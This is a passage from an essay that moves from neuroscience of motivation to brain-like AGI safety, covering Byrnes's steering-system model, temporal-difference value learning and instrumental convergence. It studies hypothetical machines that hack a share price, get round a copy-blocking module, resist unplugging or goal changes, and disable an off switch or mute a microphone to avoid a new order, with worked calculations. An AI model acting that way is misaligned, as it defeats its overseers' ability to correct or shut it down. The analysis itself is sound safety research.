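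Damasio's patients also pose a problem for a theory that puts emotion outside the neocortex. The best known of them had lost tissue in the orbitofrontal region, the part of the cortex above the eyes. *Neural Correlates for Apathy*, a review of the circuits involved in motivation, links this region to insight and appropriate social conduct and describes a loop connecting it to structures deep in the brain. The patients still had a hypothalamus and a brainstem. Their troubles suggest that good decisions depend on emotion, as Damasio concluded, and that emotion can't guide decisions without the cortex.

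### Animals without a cortex

If basic motives originate below the neocortex, an animal should keep them after experimenters remove its neocortex, and rats largely do. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, reviewed decades of such experiments and found that a casual observer would see nothing grossly wrong with a recovered rat in an ordinary cage. These rats climb, groom, swim, eat and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, and females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups to maturity, though with some deficits. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy move purposefully and can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight.

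Play is a useful test of motivation because nothing forces a young rat to do it. In play fights, one rat often ends up pinning the other on its back. For *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex from newborn rats and later watched them play in pairs. Pairs without a cortex pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs. But they invited play as much as intact pairs did and played just as vigorously, as measured by a platform that recorded their movement. When a rat without a cortex played with an intact one, the difference in pinning disappeared.

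So losing the cortex seems to have changed how the rats played without reducing how much they wanted to play. One reason for the drop in pinning may be that they were less sensitive to touch. Removing only the parietal cortex, which handles touch, cut pinning by 65%, and numbing the upper back reduced pinning even in intact rats. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, found another reason. Their rats attacked playmates and defended themselves as often as intact rats did, but between 25 and 40 days of age they already used adult defensive moves, which lead to fewer pins. The cortex apparently helps maintain the juvenile style of play at that age.

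Rats with almost no neocortex can also learn to pursue a reward. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which Oakley trained rats to run a two-door apparatus for food. Rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the preliminary training.

Electrical stimulation beneath the cortex can produce very strong motivation. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes animals that could send a current into their own medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres deep in the brain. Rats ran uphill over hurdles or put up with electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever that delivered the current, and some pressed it for 24 hours or more until they collapsed. Macaques refused to let go of the device that stimulated them, and a mechanic eventually rigged up a motor, of the kind that retracts an aircraft's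 landing gear, to pull it out of a monkey's grip.

It is less clear how far the results on rats apply to people. Children with hydranencephaly are born with fluid in place of most of the cortex, and Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some learned to throw a switch to turn on a toy. But adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually remain in a vegetative state. Merker cautions that such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex, so the loss of cortex may not fully explain the vegetative state. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* points out that primates depend on the cortex much more than many other animals do.

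Even in rats, these experiments show only that an animal can have motives without a neocortex. They don't test Hawkins's claim that a neocortex alone would have none. Testing that directly would mean keeping a neocortex working without the rest of the brain. With a biological neocortex, the result would tell us little, because the neocortex would probably be unconscious and its lack of goals would be no surprise. Moruzzi and Magoun discovered in the 1940s that cell groups in the brainstem activate the whole cortex, and later experiments showed that damage there can leave an animal in a coma. An artificial neocortex wouldn't necessarily be unconscious, so a direct test may have to wait until someone builds one.

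### When the frontal cortex is damaged

Damage near the midline of the frontal lobes can cause abulia, in which patients seldom start anything on their own. *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* describes people with a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes who stop beginning conversations and who, their relatives complain, just sit around the house if left to themselves. In the extreme form, akinetic mutism, patients neither move nor speak, although they seem aware of what is going on around them. If the neocortex only supplied a map, damage to it might make people worse at getting what they want, but they should still want things and try to get them.

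A surgical team that removes tumours spreading across both frontal lobes reduced the rate of such problems by sparing the anterior cingulate, a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere. In *The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome*, the team proposes that this strip and its neighbours form an "initiation system" in the neocortex. But some patients tolerate the removal of the cingulate on one side and others don't, which suggests that it isn't the only place where initiative begins.

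In a review, *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area*, Sjöberg (2021) found that patients usually lose the ability to start actions on their own for a while after surgeons remove the nearby supplementary motor area. They can still respond to events around them, and they don't seem to lose the sense of having a will. Because the condition passes, the area probably carries intentions to the muscles rather than producing them.

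*Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion* (Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues, 2026) provides more precise evidence about one step in pursuing a goal. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 68 people with frontal-lobe damage from strokes while each played a guessing game in a virtual maze. The brain normally produces a signal that marks success about a third of a second after good news, even if the success is abstract and has nothing pleasant about it. In the six patients with damage towards the back of the right anterior cingulate, the signal peaked at 0.05 microvolts on average, compared with 0.81 in the other 62.

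Six patients is a small sample, and the effect was absent on the left side, where Oerlemans and colleagues think they had too few cases to detect it. They also measured a brain signal, not how much initiative the patients showed. Still, part of the cortex appears to help register that a goal has been reached, which a map doesn't do.

In a much smaller experiment, stimulating the cortex produced something like the opposite of abulia. *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation* (Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2013) describes two people with epilepsy who had a current passed into the anterior midcingulate cortex. Both expected an imminent challenge and felt determined to overcome it. Their hearts beat faster, and they had sensations in the chest and neck. According to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, stimulating a spot five millimetres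 away had no such effect, and neither did telling the patients the current was on when it was off. The neurologist William Seeley told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the patients had "a sense of the need to act, the need to endure".

The patients' responses to the current don't show that the will to persevere is located in the cingulate cortex, so they don't prove Hawkins wrong. The same reasoning would place the motivation of the rats at the lever in a bundle of fibres. A current that enters a circuit at one point can affect all of it, as the patients' racing hearts suggest. This circuit runs from the cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex down to the striatum and pallidum, deep in the brain, then to the thalamus and back up to the cortex. Damage at very different places can disrupt it. The first patient known to have akinetic mutism, whom the neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns described in 1941, had a cyst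 in the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space at the centre of the brain.

A defender of the argument from emotion could also reply that the cingulate cortex might belong with the old brain, since some anatomists class it as a transitional type between the neocortex and simpler kinds of cortex. That would preserve the claim about the neocortex but weaken it, because the boundary would then depend on which tissue turned out to be involved in motivation.

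### Old brain and new brain

The idea of a new, rational brain wrapped around an old, emotional one goes back to the "triune brain" theory, which divided the human brain into reptilian, early mammalian and later mammalian layers. "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside," a paper by the psychologist Joseph Cesario and his colleagues, argues against this idea. Reptiles and birds have a structure related to the neocortex, the pallium, which the neuroscientist Paul Cisek traces back to the earliest vertebrates, so evolution did not add the neocortex on top of a finished reptile brain. Supposedly old parts, such as the thalamus and cerebellum, also grew considerably in the human line.

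If early vertebrates already had a pallium, the emotional systems may have evolved alongside it and come to depend on it. That weakens the argument that emotions must be independent of the cortex because they are older. The neocortex also relies on other parts of the brain to think. Nearly all the sensory information that reaches it passes through the thalamus, and the basal ganglia and hippocampus contribute to human thought and memory. Hawkins himself proposes that cortical columns evolved from mapping machinery in the old brain.

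But Hawkins's argument doesn't really need the layers, because one can divide the brain by what its parts do instead of by their age. Some parts, including the neocortex, the hippocampus and much of the amygdala, start with almost no knowledge and learn throughout life. Genes specify more of how other parts work, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make food attractive and suffocation terrible before the animal has learned anything. Hawkins's claim is then that a learning system can acquire a model of the world without acquiring the values that the inborn system supplies.

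In that form the claim is plausible. The rats without a cortex had a full set of basic motives but a poor model of the world. Patients with akinetic mutism may be nearly the opposite, since they seem to follow what is happening but do nothing about it. They are the closest thing in medicine to Hawkins's map, although many of them have damage in the cortex, where he wouldn't expect motivation to originate.

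Ordinary adult goals need both the cortex and older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem. Someone saving for a house is probably moved in part by wishes for safety and comfort that people share with other mammals. But nothing in the brainstem represents a mortgage, so the cortex has to work out what the goal is, maintain it for years and recognise when the person has reached it.

"Copying the neocortex" could mean two things. Hawkins wants to copy the circuit that all columns share and let it learn from scratch. There is little reason to expect such a machine to feel hunger or fear, or to have a will to live. He accepts that it might do nothing until engineers gave it some motivation, and its behaviour would then depend heavily on what they added. One could also copy an adult's neocortex faithfully. That copy would include the regions that keep people going when a task gets hard, and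 whatever traces a lifetime of wanting things had left in the connections between neurons.

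## What makes a brain-like machine act, and how that part can go wrong

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that nobody would want to send a crew of robots to Mars to build and then discover that they spent the whole day lying in the sun. A good model of Mars would contain what the robots need to know to build a shelter, and also where the sunny spots are, but it wouldn't give them a reason to prefer building. For that, they need a part that ranks plans, which the comparison of the neocortex to a map leaves out.

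Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years on this question. He credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the brain and agrees with him that intelligence and motives are separate, but he expects brain-like machines to be dangerous. "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" he writes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026. A useful machine would have a cortex-like part and something to direct it, so the machine could be dangerous even if the cortex-like part is harmless.

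### How a brain ranks plans

Hawkins explains human motivation as an exchange between the old brain and the neocortex. In his example, hunger arises in the old brain, and the neocortex recalls two places that had food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. To the neocortex these are neutral facts, but the old brain links tigers with danger, and it releases cortisol and other chemicals that make the person drop the idea of crossing the field.

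Byrnes turned this into a more exact model, which divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system whose rules the genes specify. The learning system includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering system, which Byrnes also calls the "Judge", is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning system proposes plans, and the steering system scores them. Plans that score well turn into action, and the others fade.

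The steering system would explain why a squirrel and a person learn such different things with similar learning machinery. Byrnes suggests, admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards high social status. Similarly, a single learning program can master chess or Go, depending on which game its reward function scores.

The steering system's rules need their own sensory processing. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird. Evolution couldn't have attached this reflex to the visual cortex, Byrnes argues, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. The brainstem has a separate visual system for such tasks. The drawback is that the steering system has no direct access to what the animal learns, and it contains no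 circuit for learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce.

Some indirect evidence supports this division. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if these regions contain many special-purpose rules and the cortex mostly repeats one learning circuit. But Byrnes says that only a few neuroscientists agree with him about which parts of the brain learn from scratch, while a few disagree and most have never considered the idea.

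### How value spreads from a goal to its means

Engineers who build a Mars robot on this plan have to write its steering system, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how they would make that system recognise a colony as good. Suppose they manage it. The robot then finds that a colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant that has run out. The robot has to think of ways to get more, and the steering system has to approve the promising ones, though it contains no concept of a lubricant.

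Byrnes's solution is for approval to spread backwards. When the learning system imagines an oxygen machine leading to a colony, the steering system records that the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. The gear can then inherit value from the oxygen machine, and the lubricant from the gear. Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for this kind of inheritance, the temporal-difference rule:

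V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is a step in the plan and s′ is the next step. V(s) is the value the machine currently stores for s, and r is any reward it receives right away. The discount γ makes a later reward count for a little less than an immediate one. The bracket contains the error, which is the difference between what s now appears to be worth and its stored value. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the machine corrects each time.

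Let the colony have a fixed value of 1, and suppose no earlier step brings any reward of its own. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value of "oxygen machine" starts at 0 and rises on the first pass to 0.5 × (0.9 × 1) = 0.45. On the second pass it rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.675, and it goes on closing half of the remaining gap to 0.9. If the robot runs through the whole plan in order each time, from lubricant to colony, the values develop like this:

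| Pass | Lubricant | Gear | Oxygen machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| After many passes | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

By the third pass, the robot has begun to favour plans that lead to a lubricant, although nobody wrote a rule about lubricants. Brains seem to do something similar. According to Asterisk, researchers found that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely match the error in the bracket.

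The means now have stored values, which they can keep after the goal loses its own. Suppose that after many passes through the plan, mission control cancels the colony, and the colony's value drops to 0. The next time the robot runs through the plan, the oxygen machine's value falls only to 0.45. The values of the gear and the lubricant don't change on that pass, because the rule compares each of them with the old value of the step after it. The lubricant's value doesn't change on the following pass either. If the robot never runs through the plan after the cancellation, every step keeps the value it had.

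So in a machine that stores values, an instrumental motive may persist long after the goal it serves is gone, or even permanently. A machine could avoid this by planning all the way to the end every time, since it would then detect immediately that the colony had been called off. But long plans are slow to work through, which is why storing values is useful.

### A badly written goal

Byrnes finds two places where this design can fail. One is the rule that the engineers write, which may differ from what they want (a misspecified goal). His main example is a machine that runs a company. The shareholders threaten to sue unless its steering system has a single rule, that a higher share price is good and a lower one is bad. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions, but it keeps learning and works out how to hack the stock exchange and set the share price to infinity. It also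 prepares to stop anyone from reversing this, and Byrnes's story ends with a pandemic and military robots.

Share price is obviously a poor choice of goal, but Byrnes responds by asking what the engineers should write instead, and how. The steering system doesn't understand the world, so whatever they write will be a crude approximation of what they mean, and a capable machine that pursues the approximation may do something very different from what they intended. The point holds even without the pandemic, since a machine that merely faked the share price would satisfy its rule without doing what its owners wanted.

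Byrnes also expects engineers to choose such goals because they work well at first. If you asked a machine-learning researcher to build a system that increases a bank balance, the code would almost certainly contain a reward for the bank balance. Byrnes thinks this would work until the machine was capable enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website. No animal has a drive to increase a bank balance. He predicts that engineers will include curiosity, because a machine can't become intelligent without it, and drives like the bank balance, because they are easy to write. He predicts they will leave out compassion, because nobody knows how the brain produces it and the machine will run without it.

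Part of this argument depends on the steering system being simple. But engineers could train a neural network to recognise good plans, and it might be very complicated without wanting anything. Byrnes had reasoned in 2021 that a judge with real understanding would need motives of its own, which would pose the same problem again. He accepted the objection when a reader raised it, but asked how anyone would train such a network. Five thousand examples of a machine accepting correction and five thousand of a machine resisting it might not teach the network the intended difference. Developers of language models already face this training problem when they derive rewards from human preferences. A learned judge can account for far more than a hand-written rule, but its mistakes are harder to find by reading the code.

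Hawkins expects engineers to build in safety features as well. His car normally obeys its pedals, but it brakes by itself if it is about to hit something. Byrnes favours such features and tries to work out one that would keep a machine from copying itself. Engineers could add a module that detects when something is copying the source code and blocks it. This would help while the machine was young and prone to blunders. Later, if the machine had a reason to copy itself, it would look for a way round the module, which would be much less intelligent than the machine. A car's automatic braking doesn't have to withstand anything trying to get round it. Byrnes thinks the module would last only if the machine also wanted it to work, which again depends on the steering system.

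### A badly learned goal

The other possible failure is in the stored values. These are estimates, and they can drift away from how the steering system would score the real outcome. A machine may then pursue something its own reward function wouldn't score highly. Such a mislearned goal can arise even if the engineers write the reward function perfectly. The robot that still seeks lubricant for a cancelled colony is a mild case.

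Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of a mislearned goal. *A Thousand Brains* has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins thinks it should. He describes people as intelligent models living in the neocortex, trapped in a body that "an ignorant brute, the old brain" largely controls. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to outwit his own steering system and see no risk that a machine might do the same.

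Byrnes also argues that Hawkins contradicts himself. If the neocortex's model has no goals or values, as Hawkins writes elsewhere in the book, then it can't want a better future or try to thwart the brainstem. Byrnes concludes that all motives ultimately come from the steering system, including noble ones like wanting to understand the universe. He thinks the wish to thwart the old brain grew out of old-brain drives, perhaps curiosity or the desire for respect, which became attached to ideas that the brainstem can't represent.

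This account makes the example slightly less alarming than it first looks. After years of learning, some of Hawkins's drives are working against others, as happens to anyone on a diet, which is different from his cortex working against everything beneath it. But an engineer wouldn't find that very reassuring, because the system still ends up pursuing a goal that nobody wrote into it, against some of the signals that are supposed to steer it.

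### LeCun's design and Monty

LeCun wrote with Zador that AI needs no survival instinct, but he has also proposed a machine with an engineered version of hunger. The two positions are consistent because he has always accepted that people can build drives into machines. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes a design in which a world model predicts the results of the machine's possible actions and a cost module scores each prediction. The machine then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The cost function is known and every module is differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change to an action would alter the cost. This lets it compare actions without trying them out.

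The cost module has two parts. An "intrinsic cost" models basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger, and engineers hardwire it so that training can't alter it. A trainable "critic" predicts future intrinsic cost. A short-term memory stores past situations with their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules when the machine switches tasks.

So LeCun's intrinsic cost does the job of Byrnes's steering system, and the critic does the job of the stored values. Asterisk also notes that the two designs overlap substantially. LeCun's design can therefore fail in both of the ways Byrnes describes. A fixed intrinsic cost has the advantage that engineers can inspect it and know it won't change. But the machine has to rely on the critic whenever a reward is far off, and the critic changes in ways meant to model the influence of culture, norms and other people. Many of the machine's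 everyday preferences would therefore be learned rather than written by engineers.

LeCun's design also needs a controller, which engineers have so far built only in parts. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026) lists some of these parts. Some systems choose to learn from the data they are most uncertain about, which greatly reduces the amount of data they need. Others reward themselves for finding something new. But the paper concludes that no current AI combines selecting inputs, adjusting rewards and switching between modes of operation in one architecture.

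Monty, the system Hawkins's own project is building, is at an earlier stage on motives. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, Monty builds its models of the world without any reward signals. The *FAQ* compares this to a child who has watched a parent ride a bicycle and understands what the pedals are for before getting on. Trial and error with rewards could refine the child's balance, but discovering cycling that way from nothing might take thousands of years. The project may later use reinforcement learning for such fine adjustments, which it assigns to the subcortical side.

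The Thousand Brains Project plans to pass goals down from module to module. The project's *Decompose Goals into Subgoals & Communicate* uses the example of setting a dinner table. A module that models dinner tables receives the goal of a table ready for a meal. It detects that the fork is in the wrong place and sends a goal to the module that models forks, which sends one to whatever controls the hand. None of these modules could set the table alone, and the project has no plans for a central planner. In *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a team member explains that making coffee would draw in turn on modules for planning a day, the layout of the kitchen, coffee machines and power buttons.

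The example starts when the top module "would receive" its goal, without specifying where that goal comes from. In a home robot, the goal could be the owner's request. But a robot on Mars would have to choose between requests, and decide what to do when nobody had made one. It would need the steering system to rank its options.

The team hasn't reached that problem yet. Its 2025 paper, *Thousand-Brains Systems*, lists the coordination of actions that change the outside world among the topics it has not considered. A member of the project's forum has since proposed a long list of extra modules, including one to give Monty an affinity for human social cues. Viviane Clay, a researcher on the project, replied in the thread, *The road to a Generally-Intelligent Monty?*, that the team doesn't plan to add fundamentally new components. She called learning causes and producing actions to achieve goals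 "the biggest open question in our theory at the moment" and the main subject for brainstorming in the coming year.

It is reasonable for the team to get perception working first, but Byrnes wants someone to learn how to steer an artificial neocortex before anyone finishes building one. He points out that Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear reactor before he built one.

### Leaving the steering part out

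If the steering system is the source of the trouble, engineers might leave it out and build a tool AI, a system meant to answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. People could ask it how to make an oxygen machine and then decide for themselves whether to make one. It would learn only by predicting its data, so nobody would have to write a reward function. Byrnes was briefly enthusiastic about this idea and has given several reasons for changing his mind.

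One reason is that he came to think it offered weaker guarantees of safety than he had hoped. Another is that people won't be satisfied with it, because they want robots and machines that do the work. He doubts that the world could agree to forgo these without solid proof that building them would be catastrophic. He has been right about the demand so far, since developers have put great effort into turning language models into agents.

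His most interesting reason is that a system without rewards may not be able to think well enough. In his picture of the cortex, ideas compete, and an idea gets stronger when it predicts correctly or leads to reward. Prediction is enough for learning that dropped balls bounce, but not for judging self-fulfilling ideas. "I will move my arm" is a correct prediction whenever the arm then moves, so its accuracy can't show whether moving the arm was a good idea.

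The same problem arises for a tool AI, which has no arm to move but still has to think. Suppose it is working on a hard geometry problem and predicts that it will look for a symmetry. It then looks for one, so the prediction is correct, but a prediction that it would try random numbers would have come true in the same way. To learn which way of thinking works better, the system needs a signal that one of them brought it closer to an answer. Byrnes argued in 2021 that without this signal it can give immediate answers, as the language model GPT-3 did, but can't learn to break a problem down, brainstorm and abandon dead ends. He said he was sceptical but wouldn't want to discourage others from trying.

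Language models have since provided a partial test of Byrnes's argument. A base model learns only by prediction, yet it picks up a good deal of problem-solving technique, because the people who wrote its training text had already learned through their own rewards which methods work. Byrnes's argument doesn't account for this. But the rewards for correct answers that developers add in post-training are close to the signal he said was missing, so his claim that hard problems call for reward-guided thought has held up fairly well.

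A tool AI may still be possible. Rewarding a system for right answers in geometry rewards good thinking, and the system could learn from this without caring what happens outside the problem. Drexler similarly remarks that training a program to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. Whether such rewards give language models unintended goals depends on how training works in practice.

Byrnes suggests that even a system that only builds models may need more than curiosity to steer it, because a curious machine might look for patterns in the shapes of clouds forever and never learn about people or technology. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces, and he thinks a machine learning from scratch would need something like it. Engineers could probably switch these drives off later, because by then the machine would have learned that information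 is useful and would seek it for that reason. Curated text may provide some of this steering for language models, since people have already decided what is worth writing down.

This matters most if future AI systems are brain-like. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they become very dangerous. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he said that ChatGPT would "crash and burn" if someone asked it to found and run a company. But language models have so far kept improving quickly. Asterisk notes that many AI researchers think large enough models won't need to learn continuously or have an explicit model of the world, and that if they are right, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes doesn't discourage people from working on language model safety, in case he is wrong.

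### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to limit the harm a machine can do, using terms he credits to Joe Carlsmith. Option control takes away the machine's opportunities to do harm, for instance by keeping it off the internet. Motivation control gives it motives that would keep it from taking those opportunities. He told the Future of Life Institute that option control can add a layer of protection but isn't a plan in itself. For motivation control, he would start from people, who are at least sometimes kind when they have nothing to gain from it.

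He thinks intelligence doesn't automatically make someone kind. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science, made elaborate plans that succeeded, and could answer questions about what is honourable, but weren't motivated by the answers. He therefore attributes ethical behaviour to social instincts, which are part of the steering system and vary from person to person. If researchers could identify the rules behind compassion and the wish to follow norms, engineers could build something similar into a machine's reward function.

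The difficulty is that the brainstem represents so little of the world. A scientist feels ashamed when she makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, yet nothing in her brainstem represents a colleague or a mistake. Byrnes's answer, described in Asterisk, is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one uses activity in the learning system to predict a particular reaction of the steering system, such as laughter. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken. For example, a baby laughs at a hint of danger in a safe setting, as in tickling or peekaboo. The circuit that predicts laughter gradually responds to subtler mixtures of threat and safety, and eventually the grown child laughs at an awkward remark.

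Songbirds offer some evidence that innate rewards can depend on learned content in this way. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to or further from the memorised version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and it performs the song as learned. The genes can't have specified the song in advance, so the reward must use something the bird has stored. However, copying a song is very different from compassion, and Asterisk describes the details of Byrnes's theory as "far from validated".

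Byrnes would also leave some human instincts out of a machine, including jealousy, bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. He treats human instincts as a starting point because they aren't enough by themselves. They normally develop in a human body and a human culture, and children who grow up without human company turn out badly. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the latest revision of his series makes the design of reward functions a research priority alongside the study of social instincts.

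Hinton has recently had a similar idea. Asterisk reports that he has become more optimistic because evolution gave mammals a maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a mother far more intelligent and powerful than itself. According to the essay, this is a possible but speculative research programme, and testing ideas like Byrnes's would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years. The essay adds that even a complete understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

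## How an ordinary goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself

A machine may acquire a motive to survive without evolution, a living body or a copied brain. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a goal and the ability to plan are enough. In a conference talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said this was true whether engineers used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He chose a deliberately harmless example, a robot that plays chess.

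The robot's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects its engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against murder. The robot also has reasons to break into other computers for processing power and to rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. And it would try to improve its own program, because a faster search algorithm, once found, helps in every later game. If the engineers locked the code, the robot would look for a way around the lock, perhaps by writing a second program to do what the first one couldn't.

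The usual form of this idea is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012. He argued that certain means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. If he is right, we can predict part of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal.

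The argument that a machine would protect itself holds only if its final goal extends some way into the future. A system that aims only to give the best answer to the current question gains nothing from still existing tomorrow.

Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the same goals matters more than surviving. A program that has copied itself loses little if someone deletes the original, because the copy will pursue the same goal. But if someone changes the goal, all of the program's later work may go towards something else. Omohundro expects the copies to protect themselves anyway, since each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Both allow exceptions to keeping the same goals. A system that had run out of money might accept payment to promote a company's products, and an agent that nobody trusted might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that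 others would make deals with it.

They differ more over how rational a machine would make itself. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expects an AI to remove every such flaw until it behaves like the perfectly rational agent of economics. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to fix them. But even a machine that is far from perfectly rational can have a reason to avoid shutdown, as long as it can compare two plans and choose the one more likely to succeed.

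### The coffee robot as a calculation

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell told LeCun and Zador that his claim about the coffee robot was "a simple mathematical observation". He had in mind a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action yields some reward and determines the probability of each possible next state.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Before setting out, it can spend one step disabling its off switch. A reward that arrives one step later is worth 99% as much.

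Going straight for the coffee: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

Disabling the switch first: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

A robot that picks the higher number disables the switch. Nothing in the calculation represents fear or a wish to live. If the robot had a loose wheel with a 5% chance of falling off, it would use a step to tighten the wheel for the same reason.

Russell said the robot would disable the switch however small the chance of shutdown, but that is true only if disabling it has no downside. Here the delay lowers the coffee's value by 1%, so the robot would leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown were below 1%.

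In Russell's own version, the robot has a button that switches off the human. Zador objected that this was a strange solution, like answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638. He thought that a robot which attacked people would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful one could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador is right that the robot has no reason to prefer violence. If a nonviolent method works as well and carries less risk, the robot will choose it, but people still won't be able to switch the robot off.

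The obvious remedy is to penalize the robot for disabling the switch. Any penalty above 0.04 is enough. With a penalty of 0.05, disabling the switch yields 0.94, so the robot goes straight for the coffee, which yields 0.95.

But suppose the robot could also spend one step locking the kitchen door, so that nobody can reach the switch. The penalty doesn't cover locking doors, so this plan still yields 0.99. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If designers penalise the plan that scores best, the next best is often a very similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. They could penalise locking doors too, and then whatever the robot found after that. Penalising anything that makes a shutdown less likely would be too broad, because making good coffee does that too.

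### A new order for tea

In Byrnes's version of the story, nobody wants to switch the robot off. The robot is about to fetch coffee when it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Its learning system predicts that the robot will hear the order and then want only to fetch tea, so the coffee will never arrive. The steering system rejects this outcome because nobody has changed it yet, and it still scores plans by whether they lead to coffee. The learning system then proposes muting the microphone so that the robot won't hear the order. The steering system approves because this plan leads to coffee.

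Hawkins asks in *A Thousand Brains* why anyone would design a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones. In Byrnes's example, the designers gave the robot a goal and the robot judged the later request by that goal, so nobody had to design it to ignore later requests.

Giving the robot a better goal, such as "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise", would help. Byrnes agrees, but says nobody knows how to install a goal like that precisely. The wording also matters, because if only the orders it hears count, the robot still has a reason to mute the microphone.

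LeCun said that designers should be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when problems appear, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since a powerful system had been running on the wrong objective. Both had a point, but Facebook's engineers could correct the mistake partly because their software, unlike Byrnes's robot, couldn't foresee the correction or do anything to prevent it.

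### How long the motive lasts and how strong it is

LeCun didn't dispute the arithmetic but doubted that anyone would build such a robot without safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, moderated the exchange and concluded that they disagreed about whether people could fix the mismatch between a machine's goals and human values. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

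LeCun is right that, for a single cup, the motive ends when the coffee arrives, at least if the robot recalculates the value of each plan. (A machine that relies on stored values, like the Mars robot that still seeks lubricant for a cancelled colony, might keep the motive longer.) But by then the robot may already have disabled its off switch, and it would gain nothing by repairing it. The owner then couldn't use the switch, even though the robot no longer has a reason to resist being turned off.

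Most useful machines also have more than one errand. Suppose the robot delivers one coffee per step, faces the same 5% risk each time, and stays off for good if anyone switches it off. The nth coffee is then worth 0.95ⁿ × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ to a robot that leaves its switch alone, and 0.99ⁿ to one that starts by disabling it. The totals are as follows:

| Number of coffees | Leaving the switch alone | Disabling it first | Penalty needed to prevent this |
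|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 62.8 | 46.8 |
| No limit | 16.0 | 99.0 | 83.0 |

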